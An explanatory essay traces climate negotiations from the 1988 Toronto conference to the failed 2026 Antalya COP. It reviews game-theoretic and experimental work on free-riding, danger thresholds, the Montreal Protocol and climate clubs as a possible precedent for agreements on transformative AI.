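# Climate negotiations as a precedent for agreements on distant threats, and how far the precedent fits transformative AI

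## What governments agreed on climate change, from 1992 to 2026

In climate negotiations, the world's governments try to limit emissions of the greenhouse gases that warm the planet, chiefly carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning coal, oil and gas. The talks began in earnest at the end of the 1980s and are based on a 1992 treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which nearly every state has joined. It led to two further treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Sovereign states have rarely negotiated for so long over bearing costs now to limit a danger that lies mostly in the future. The talks are therefore an obvious precedent for agreements on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did.

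In this subject, a commitment is any promise by a government to limit or change what it does, whether or not the promise is legally binding. It is binding if it is a duty under a treaty in force for that government. Even then, no world authority can force the government to comply, and it can leave any of the three climate treaties on a year's notice once it has been a member for three years. Free-riding means benefiting from other countries' restraint without restraining oneself. If Germany emits a tonne less CO2, Brazil avoids some warming whether or not it cuts its own emissions. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote, campaign or set an agenda. Warming has little salience for a voter who tells a pollster it worries her but votes on taxes and hospitals.

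| Date | Promise | Who made it | Did it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, Toronto | Cut CO2 about 20% below 1988 levels by 2005 | Scientists and policy makers at a conference | No |
| 1989, Noordwijk | Stabilise CO2 emissions "as soon as possible" | Industrialised countries | No |
| 1992, convention | Report emissions and plan policies; aim to return to 1990 levels | All members report; industrialised countries share the aim | Reporting and planning, yes; reaching the 1990 level, no |
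| 1995, Berlin | Negotiate numerical limits for industrialised countries only | Members of the convention | Only as terms for the coming talks |
| 1997, Kyoto | Emissions about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 | Industrialised countries | Yes, from 2005, for those that ratified |
| 2009, Copenhagen | Hold warming below 2°C; self-chosen targets for 2020 | Most governments, one by one | No |
| 2015, Paris | Hold warming well below 2°C; a new national pledge every five years | All members | Making and reporting on a pledge, yes; meeting it, no |
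| 2023, Dubai | Transition away from fossil fuels | All members | No |
| 2026, Antalya | Electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035 | Nobody: the proposed pact failed | No |

### From Toronto to Rio

The first numerical target for cutting emissions came from a conference that could not bind governments. In June 1988, more than 300 scientists and policy makers from 46 countries met in Toronto. In its closing statement, the World Conference on The Changing Atmosphere (1988) warned of consequences that could be "second only to a global nuclear war". It called for CO2 emissions to be cut by about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005, half through more efficient energy use and half through changes in energy supply. The participants meant this as a first step, and cited an estimate that emissions would have to fall by more than 50% before the concentration of CO2 in the air stopped rising. They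 also asked for the main elements of a framework convention to be ready by 1992. Such a treaty sets an aim, institutions and reporting duties, and leaves specific limits to later agreements. Governments met the deadline, but did not include the 20% cut in the convention.

Ministers discussed emissions targets at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, in November 1989. A few days earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Under a Cloud*, the administration of George H. W. Bush wanted to leave international action to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments had set up in 1988 to assess the science. William Reilly of the Environmental Protection Agency, who led the American delegation, reportedly wanted to go further and discuss stabilisation by the end of the century. But the United States, along with Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union, opposed setting a date.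 In the *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* (1989), the industrialised nations agreed to stabilise their CO2 emissions "as soon as possible", and the declaration recorded the year 2000 only as the view of "many" of them. A White House (1989) statement announced American agreement, also without a date.

At Noordwijk, ministers asked the IPCC to study whether the Toronto figure, a 20% cut by 2005, was feasible. The IPCC (1990) listed the request as "unfinished business" that it hoped to complete before the Second World Climate Conference, due in Geneva that November. The Geneva conference did not produce a common goal either. *Global-Warming Conference Sets No Goals on Gases*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the Soviet Union said it could not afford to deal with the problem and the United States said it was sceptical that the problem existed,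 while several countries announced their own targets.

Formal treaty talks opened in February 1991. The European Community wanted industrialised countries to accept a duty to return their CO2 emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States refused any binding target with a date, and President Bush's attendance at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992 was in doubt until the other countries gave way. The compromise, in Article 4 of the convention, put the date and the level in separate paragraphs. In one, developed countries recognise that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help. In the next, they agree to report on their policies "with the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. Neither paragraph obliges a country to reach the 1990 level by 2000.

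The convention's stated objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", though the negotiators did not specify the level. Every member must compile an inventory of its emissions, draw up a national programme and report on both. Members meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP, and the meetings are numbered in order.

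Beyond these general duties, the convention divides its members into two groups. Annex I lists the industrialised countries, which are the 1992 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) together with Russia and other formerly communist states of Europe. These countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, and the richer ones also agreed to help pay for action elsewhere. All other members, including China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, had only the general duties. The negotiators based this division on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which developed countries should take the lead. The Toronto participants had argued much the same four years earlier, reasoning that industrialised countries were the main source of the gases.

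The US Senate approved the treaty on these terms by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify it. The convention entered into force in March 1994.

### Kyoto and its limits

At COP1, in Berlin in the spring of 1995, governments declared the aim they had written at Rio inadequate and agreed to negotiate numerical limits on emissions within set periods. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, kept the 1992 division between Annex I countries and the rest, and made it stricter. The new limits would apply to Annex I countries, and the talks would introduce no new commitments for anyone else. The American delegation accepted those terms.

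On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the talks were due to finish, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the United States should not sign a protocol that limited the emissions of Annex I countries unless it also set scheduled limits for developing countries within the same period. The United States should also not sign a protocol that would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition directly contradicted the Berlin Mandate. The resolution had no legal force, but ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, and no senator had voted against these conditions.

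In Kyoto in December 1997, American negotiators agreed to a protocol of the kind the Senate had just ruled out. Industrialised countries together were to bring their emissions of six greenhouse gases at least 5% below 1990 levels, on average, over 2008 to 2012. The European Union was to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%, while Russia could stay at its 1990 level and Australia could rise 8% above its own. A country could meet part of its limit by buying allowances from another, or by paying for cuts in a developing country. The limits were binding, and a country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the following period, with 30% added.

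The protocol would take effect only after at least 55 members of the convention had ratified it, including Annex I countries that together accounted for at least 55% of all Annex I CO2 emissions in 1990. The first condition was easy to meet. The second gave large emitters great weight, because the United States alone made up about 36% of that total and Russia about 17%. The protocol could take effect without the United States, since the other Annex I countries accounted for about 64%, but not if Russia also stayed out, which would leave about 47%.

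President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. American opponents had objected mainly that it set no limits for large developing countries such as China and India, according to Carbon Brief. The other countries went ahead, but without the United States the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after the conference that produced it.

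Canada avoided its binding limit under the Kyoto Protocol by withdrawing. Its emissions had risen well above its target, and in December 2011 Stephen Harper's government gave notice that it would leave. The environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly to buy other countries' allowances. Canada's membership ended in December 2012, two weeks before the end of the period its limit covered, and it paid no penalty.

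Governments agreed to amend the Kyoto Protocol to add a second period, from 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take new limits under it. Countries ratified the amendment so slowly that it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### Copenhagen, Paris and the turn to national pledges

Governments had planned to settle what would follow Kyoto at COP15, in Copenhagen in December 2009, and more than a hundred heads of state and government attended. The draft treaty texts were far from ready, and on the last day the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated a short political statement among themselves, the Copenhagen Accord. It set a goal of holding warming below 2°C. Developed countries would submit their own emission targets for 2020, and developing countries would submit their own planned actions.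 Developed countries would also raise 100 billion dollars a year for poorer countries by 2020.

The annual conferences take decisions by consensus, so a few countries can block a text that nearly all the others accept. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a handful of others objected to the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, in part because so few countries had written it. The conference therefore only "took note" of it, which gave it no legal standing. Governments still submitted targets, and a year later, in Cancún, the full conference endorsed most of the accord's content. China and India had set numerical targets for the first time, though they chose the targets themselves and had no obligation to meet them.

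The Paris Agreement of December 2015 made this the general method. Instead of negotiating emissions targets with other governments, each member writes its own climate plan, officially called a "nationally determined contribution" but referred to here as a national pledge. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls these pledges the backbone of the agreement. The common goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5°C. No formula divides that goal among countries, so every member could keep its pledge and the world could still miss the goal.

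Whether a provision of the Paris Agreement is legally binding depends largely on its verb. Each member "shall" prepare a pledge, submit a new one every five years, pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it, and report its emissions and progress. Developed countries "shall" also provide finance to developing ones, but the agreement sets no amount. These are legal duties, but achieving the pledge is not. Each new pledge "will" go beyond the last, which lawyers mostly read as a strong expectation, and developed countries "should" keep taking the lead with cuts across their whole economies. In the final hours of the Paris conference, American lawyers noticed that the provision on developed countries' cuts said "shall", and the conference accepted the change to "should" as the correction of a mistake. The committee that oversees compliance is not allowed to punish anyone.

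The US Constitution was a major reason for this design. An agreement with binding emission limits would have needed 67 votes in the Senate. President Obama joined Paris without a Senate vote. His position, as the law professor Michael Gerrard described it to Carbon Brief, was that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States. That is true of the size of the emission cuts, but the duties to submit pledges and to report are binding. The agreement took effect in under eleven months, while Kyoto took seven years.

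At COP28, in Dubai in 2023, governments called for a transition away from fossil fuels and a tripling of renewable energy capacity by 2030. The fossil fuel language was the most explicit statement so far about the cause of climate change. It came 31 years after the convention was signed and created no duty for any particular country.

### The United States leaves

A US president acting alone can join the Paris Agreement or leave it. Donald Trump's first administration gave notice in November 2019, the earliest date the rules allowed, and the United States left a year later, on the day after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined in early 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on the day he returned to office. The United Nations told the other members in *United States of America* (2025) that it had received notice on 27 January 2025 and that the withdrawal would take effect one year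 later. According to Harvard Law School, the only other countries outside the agreement are Libya, Yemen and Iran.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the country out of the 1992 convention itself, along with the IPCC and 64 other international bodies. No other state has announced that it would leave the convention. Under Article 25, a member withdraws by notifying the UN Secretary-General in writing. According to the Secretary-General's circular to the members, *United States of America* (United Nations, 2026), the United States gave this notice on 27 February 2026, and its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. Until then it legally remains a member and has a duty to report its emissions, but it has already stopped reporting them.

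American law does not settle whether a president alone may withdraw from a treaty that the Senate approved. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 1979, but Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator who helped write the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that practice and mainstream legal opinion favour the president. It is less certain whether the United States could rejoin, and no court has ruled on the matter. Biniaz and the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway think that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a future president could rejoin without a new vote and membership would resume 90 days later. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, disagrees and sees no way back into the climate treaties.

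The immediate effect was modest, because the United States had already stopped taking part. It had sent no delegation to the 2025 talks and had ended its payments, which normally covered about 22% of the core budget of the convention's secretariat. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, expected better outcomes without Trump's negotiators. Biniaz thought agreement might become harder to reach, because the United States had often acted as a broker.

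### The failure at Antalya

COP31 met in Antalya, Turkey, from 9 to 22 November 2026. Turkey and Australia shared the presidency, and the United States sent no delegation. The conference overran by two days, more than any earlier COP, and was the first since Copenhagen to end without a cover decision, the political text that sums up what members have agreed.

Governments at COP31 failed to agree on the Antalya Pact. According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), the final draft would have reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal while acknowledging that temperatures will pass it within years. It would also have set aims for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035 and for carbon dioxide to be captured on a scale of billions of tonnes. According to *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (Global Issues, 2026), the first draft contained the Dubai wording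 on the transition away from fossil fuels, but the final draft referred to the Dubai decision without mentioning fossil fuels. The final draft also omitted an earlier version's figure of at least $120 billion a year by 2035 to help poorer countries adapt to a warmer climate.

On one account, oil exporters prevented a deal. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a group of oil-exporting states, led by Saudi Arabia and joined by Russia, that blocked any wording on fossil fuels, and a coalition of more than 130 countries that refused to adopt a text without such wording. Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) quotes Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, as saying that "some oil states" had hijacked the conference. It also quotes the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, who said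 that countries shared "the goal, and not necessarily the path to reach it". Saudi Arabia argues for cutting emissions through carbon capture and other means, without giving up particular fuels. Oil supplied 52% of its public revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The other account blames the EU. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, followed the talks for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. They report that many developing countries said in the closing session that they would accept the pact, although they found it weak on finance and already tilted towards European priorities. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels. It also demanded a "roadmap" for that transition, a voluntary Brazilian initiative on which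 COP30 had failed to agree a year earlier. They write that the EU claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, although the negotiating groups that did not support it included more than 100 developing countries.

The two counts cannot both be right about the same demand, because the convention has only 198 members. Each may be right about a different demand, since a government can want the Dubai sentence repeated without wanting a roadmap for carrying it out. The stronger European claim, that all 130 refused the pact, is harder to believe. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) names the EU, the UK and "several climate-vulnerable nations" as the countries that rejected it in the final hours. The Third World Network's account of the closed meetings is weakened by its reliance on unnamed sources, and neither publisher is a neutral observer.

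Both accounts agree that the Arab Group would not accept the fossil-fuel wording, that the EU would not accept a text without it, and that the consensus rule let each block the other. The countries that had the Dubai sentence taken out broke the deal if that sentence counts as settled since 2023, but the countries that insisted on it broke the deal if a cover decision may contain only what every member accepts on the day. The dispute over finance complicates both accounts. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, blamed rich countries for the failure on finance and oil states for the failure on fossil fuels. On the American absence, the outcome fits Biniaz's warning better than Schmidt's hope, though one conference held during a war in the Gulf is weak evidence for either.

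The collapse did not release countries from their obligations to submit pledges and report on them, because these come from the treaties and not from cover decisions. Members did adopt a number of narrower decisions, including on adaptation planning and on support for workers in declining industries. Outside the formal talks, some 80 or 90 countries (counts differ) signed up to the 35% electricity goal. Members could not agree on guidance for the next round of national pledges or on how the convention should take its decisions. The question of how to take decisions now passes automatically to the agenda of the next conference.

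## The view that free-riding between countries caused the delay

The economists Scott Barrett of Columbia University and William Nordhaus of Yale argue that climate treaties have been weak mainly because of free-riding. A country pays the whole cost of reducing its emissions, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Governments will therefore join a treaty that asks for little, but will stay out of one that asks for a lot, or leave once they have to pay. If this is right, more skilful diplomacy at Kyoto or Copenhagen would have affected the wording of the agreements more than it affected emissions.

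In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how strong the incentive to free-ride is. If a tonne of CO2 does $25 of damage worldwide, and a country with a tenth of the world's output suffers a tenth of that damage, a government that considers only its own citizens will price the tonne at $2.50. With countries at their actual sizes, prices set this way average about 12% of the price that would be best for the world. A more detailed model with 12 regions gives 11%. Free-riding also happens between generations, because people alive today pay for emissions cuts and most of the benefit goes to people who live later.

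Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, applied the argument to Kyoto. A climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts, and negotiators can easily achieve one or two of these by giving up the rest. The 1992 convention got nearly full membership and perfect compliance by requiring no cuts. Kyoto attracted China and India by giving them no limits, and Russia by giving it a limit so generous that its 2005 emissions were almost 29% below it. Canada faced a real cut, and its 2005 emissions exceeded its target by 31 percentage points of the 1990 level. Barrett did not expect Kyoto's penalty for missing a target to work, because a country would have to impose it on itself, after negotiating its next limit. Canada's withdrawal in 2011 fits his argument. IIASA (2014), a research institute near Vienna, reported on its blog a lecture in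 which Nordhaus said of Kyoto, "There were no penalties for dropping out." He made the same complaint about the Paris Agreement in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), published in Foreign Affairs.

### Why the treaty stops at three members

This explains why a single country might stay out, but not why a few willing countries could not start a treaty and let it grow. Barrett (1994) addressed that question in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so it holds without a world authority. Barrett found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

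A simple version of the model, with N identical countries, shows why. A country that cuts its emissions by q pays cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Q is the sum of all countries' cuts, and each country gains b for every unit of Q, whoever makes the cut.

1. An outsider cuts until one more unit would cost it as much as it gains. The cost of one more unit is cq and the gain is b, so it cuts b/c.
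2. The treaty's m members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. One more unit is worth mb to the group, so each member cuts mb/c.
3. Adding up members and outsiders gives Q = (b/c)(m² + N − m).
4. Now one member leaves. It reduces its own cut from mb/c to b/c. The remaining members no longer take its interests into account, and each reduces its cut by b/c. In total Q falls by 2(m − 1)b/c, which costs the leaver 2(m − 1)b²/c.
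5. The leaver also saves money, because it now pays for a cut of b/c and not of mb/c. The saving is (m² − 1)b²/2c.
6. A member's gain from staying is the loss in step 4 minus the saving in step 5, which simplifies to −(b²/2c)(m − 1)(m − 3).

A country gains by staying in a treaty with two members, breaks even with three and loses with any larger number. Its loss from leaving grows in proportion to m − 1, where m is the number of members, but its saving grows with the square of m because a larger treaty requires more of each member.

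With ten countries and b = c = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Members | Total cut | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

If all ten cooperate, each gets 50, more than five times what it gets without a treaty. But any one of them could leave and get 81.5 while the other nine kept cutting. A treaty with three members barely holds, because a member would get the same by leaving. (Nordhaus assumes that a member in this position leaves, so his treaties have only two members.) The three members get 11.5 each, while the seven outsiders get 15.5 each. Across all ten countries, this treaty delivers about 12% of what full cooperation would add.

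The treaty matters less as the number of countries grows, because its three members always add 6b/c to the total. With a hundred countries, the total would be 106b/c, compared with 100b/c with no treaty and 10,000b/c with full cooperation.

### Which assumptions the result depends on

The number three depends on the costs and benefits assumed in this model. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) shows that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation varies with the problem. For some problems it is fewer than three, and for others it is as many as 200, but a treaty that large holds only if the gains from cooperating are small. The more robust claim is therefore that a voluntary treaty can be broad or deep but not both, which fits the record from 1992 to Paris rather well.

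Real countries differ, and some mixture of high damages and low costs might in principle hold a larger group together. Nordhaus tested this with a model of 15 regions based on data for output, emissions and trade. He started with the Kyoto Protocol's original group of Annex I countries and no penalties for leaving. In every run, countries left until none were cooperating. He concluded that the protocol had been "doomed from the start".

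The model also assumes that when one country leaves, the others adjust their cuts and carry on. If they abandoned the treaty instead, a leaver in the ten-country example would get 9.5 rather than 50, so a believable threat to do this would keep every country in. But the other nine would get 41.5 each by carrying on and only 9.5 by giving up, so a leaver has good reason not to believe the threat. Repeating the game does not solve this problem. Patient players can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish each other later, but Barrett's 1994 paper allowed only threats that the players would still want to carry out when the time came. Under that restriction, a treaty among many countries did little even when the game was repeated forever.

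In the economist Bård Harstad's model in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, countries choose both their emissions and their investment in clean technology. At most three countries join a treaty that fixes both, however patient they are, but many more may join one that fixes only emissions. Countries invest little when a treaty is about to expire, because a country with plenty of clean technology can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it at the next negotiation. Short treaties are therefore bad for everybody, so members can discourage a country from staying out by threatening to sign for only a single period, with lower investment, while they wait for it to return. The threat is credible because waiting is their best choice if a country does stay out.

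Harstad's result holds only if members choose the treaty's length after they have joined. If the length is set in advance, treaties are again limited to three countries. Clean technology must also be neither too cheap nor too expensive compared with using less energy, and governments must be patient. By his formula, a treaty of all ten countries becomes possible once they value the next period at about 62% of the present one, and for sixty countries the figure is 93%. Small treaties remain possible too, so the outcome depends heavily on what countries expect of each other. Kyoto fits the model in that it limited emissions but not investment, but it departs from the model in that its negotiators fixed the length of the first period before any country had ratified.

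All these models treat a government as a single actor that calculates the national interest, and Nordhaus explicitly sets partisanship and ideology aside. The main rival explanation starts from evidence that governments do not behave this way. The payoffs may also be structured differently for other dangers, including AI.

### Laboratory games with a danger threshold

In the coalition model, every extra tonne does the same harm, and cutting emissions is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated. The 1992 convention's reference to "dangerous" interference suggests that there is a threshold the world should not cross. If everyone knows where the threshold is and crossing it would be terrible, a country whose own cut decides whether the world crosses it has a strong incentive to make that cut. Cutting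 emissions is then a coordination game, in which each country prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* showed that a climate treaty can achieve the best outcome in this case without any further enforcement.

Economists and biologists have tested free-riding in experiments where students play for real money. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account ended with less than €120, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had kept. Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%. The failures at 10% were reasonable enough, since a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 on average, while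 one who paid a fair share was left with €20. At 90%, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 on average, but half the groups still failed.

Those players could not talk to each other. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players make proposals and pledges, as negotiators do, and varied what the players knew. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither the proposal nor the pledge was binding.

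When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, no group bought enough to be safe, and even the best of the ten faced a 93% chance of disaster. On average, the groups with the uncertain threshold proposed 166 chips and pledged about 158, but bought only 77.

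*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) used the same game but varied the range of possible thresholds between groups. The width of that range determines whether a player should buy one last expensive chip when everyone else has done their part. The chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so not buying it saves €0.95. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of ten chips, not buying also adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player should buy. If the range is twenty chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the player should not. The saving equals the expected loss at a width of 15.8 chips.

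| Range of the threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break falls between a width of ten and a width of twenty, which matches the calculation. The first and last rows match the 2012 results and may come from the same groups, so the two papers are probably not fully independent evidence.

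Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the great polar ice sheets could reach a tipping point at a CO2 concentration anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Barrett told Climate Central, a science news organisation, that research could never bring the uncertainty close to zero. He and Dannenberg conclude that governments facing a threshold this uncertain will set a goal that is too low, pledge less than the goal requires and then do less than they pledged. That is a fair description of the years after Copenhagen, though several other theories predict the same behaviour.

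Better science might narrow the uncertainty about a threshold in time to help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in a ten-round game much like Milinski's. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range. A warning that narrowed it to between $84 and $156 made little difference. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised the average contribution to $124, against $101 in groups that received no warning. Seven of the ten groups that received this narrower warning paid in at least $120, compared with three of the ten without a warning, but with so few groups the difference could be chance. Only two of the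 seven reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety at a total cost of $22 per player.

Someone also has to pay for the science. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models players who can pay to learn where the threshold is. In the model, buying this information was worthwhile only if it cost much less than contributing. When buyers shared it with their group, cooperation emerged at lower levels of risk.

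The games suggest that fear of a threshold nobody can locate is a weak substitute for a penalty unless the expected loss is very large compared with the cost of the last and most expensive cuts. They do not show that cooperation must fail whenever the threshold's location is unknown, because players can tolerate more uncertainty when the loss is larger. Had the loss been €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have moved from 15.8 chips to 158, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have given a coordination game. The players also bought 77 chips where the theory predicts none, and Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups facing an uncertain threshold did more than groups facing no threshold at all. Ten students with equal budgets are also very different from 198 governments.

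### How the Montreal Protocol kept its members

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a treaty should itself penalize free-riding, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did. Under the protocol, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, because CFCs destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs also warm the planet, and Barrett cites an estimate that by 2008 the protocol had cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto was designed to.

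Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade with non-members in CFCs or products that contain them. This hardly hurts outsiders when there are few members, but each country that joins closes another market to them, until they are better off joining. The ban thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. As of 2008, members had never had to impose it. Developing countries also had to stop using CFCs, but they were given more time, and from 1990 a fund financed by rich countries paid their extra costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. The treaty's cuts were permanent, whereas Kyoto's limits lasted five years.

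The ozone problem was also much easier, as Barrett acknowledges. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and the substitutes were fairly cheap. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were also best placed to sell the replacements. The American firm DuPont alone supplied about a quarter. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that Americans would gain far more than they paid even if their country acted alone, so the United States, the largest producer, faced no prisoner's dilemma.

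But cheap substitutes do not explain everything. China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the members had agreed to create the fund, which suggests that the money mattered. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite a statistical study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify, as one would expect if the trade ban was working.

Barrett proposed in 2008 that governments take industrial greenhouse gases out of Kyoto and control them in a separate treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol. In 2016 governments did something similar when they amended the Montreal Protocol itself to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm ozone. The US Senate, which never came close to approving Kyoto, consented to this amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. But these gases too have affordable substitutes and few producers, so the case shows that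 the design can be reused on a similar problem, but is little evidence of whether it would work for coal and oil.

On this evidence, cheap substitutes and concentrated production made the treaty affordable and gave the United States a reason to lead, while the trade ban and the payments brought in countries that would otherwise have waited. Carbon dioxide lacks these favourable conditions, and a similar trade ban would be harder to apply to it. A customs officer can tell whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but can't tell from a steel beam how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making it, and two identical beams may have caused very different emissions. Montreal's negotiators considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped it as impracticable. A trade ban based on CO2 would face the same problem with almost every traded good, because the emissions come from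 making the good and are not contained in it.

### A climate club with tariffs

Nordhaus's proposal avoids this measuring problem. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the carbon content. The tariff is a penalty for staying out, so it does not need to match the emissions in any particular product.

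In his example, the United States decides whether to join when all other rich countries are already in the club and the carbon price is $25 a tonne. Without tariffs, joining costs it $8.2 billion a year, because it spends $11.6 billion more on cuts and avoids only $3.4 billion more in damage. With a 4% tariff, joining brings a net gain of $44.1 billion a year, because the United States also avoids $15.6 billion in losses from other members' tariffs and gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on countries still outside.

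Nordhaus ran his 15-region model for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or more was enough for full membership, and emissions fell by 18%. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains, and full membership would cut emissions by 36%. At $100 the club mostly failed, even with tariffs close to 10%. A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but leaves the tariff on non-members unchanged, so most countries stay out and pay the tariff. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of CO2 at about $190, and by that estimate the club works only at prices far below what the damage would justify.

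The calculation also assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate. The tariff adds $52.3 billion to the American incentive to join, and 70% of that comes from tariffs that the United States levies on others, a gain that retaliation would reduce. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation, and he warns that the danger to the trading system is a reason for caution. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reply that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, since countries refrain from tariffs only because they expect others to retaliate. They show that if retaliation is possible, linking trade to climate gives at best a coordination game, in which either everyone or nobody may end up joining. In their experiment, groups tried the link more often when a single player could impose it on the rest, but it worked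 more often when it required a large enough majority vote. Players were better off overall under the majority rule.

Trade penalties can make a large country change its policy. Barrett recalls that the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, in breach of World Trade Organization rules, and that President George W. Bush lifted them in December 2003, shortly before European counter-tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus were due to begin. But Europe was defending its own exporters under rules that the United States had accepted. A club would punish countries for refusing to sign a treaty. Many of those countries would regard the punishment as illegitimate, and Barrett thought that it might start a trade war.

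### The European Union's carbon border charge

No government has tried a climate club in Nordhaus's sense. The nearest thing is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers for the emissions from producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report these emissions since October 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported from January 2026. Importers pay it by buying certificates, which go on sale in February 2027 under rules adopted in 2025. The certificate price follows the price of permits in the EU's own carbon market, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 while it withdraws its own producers' free permits.

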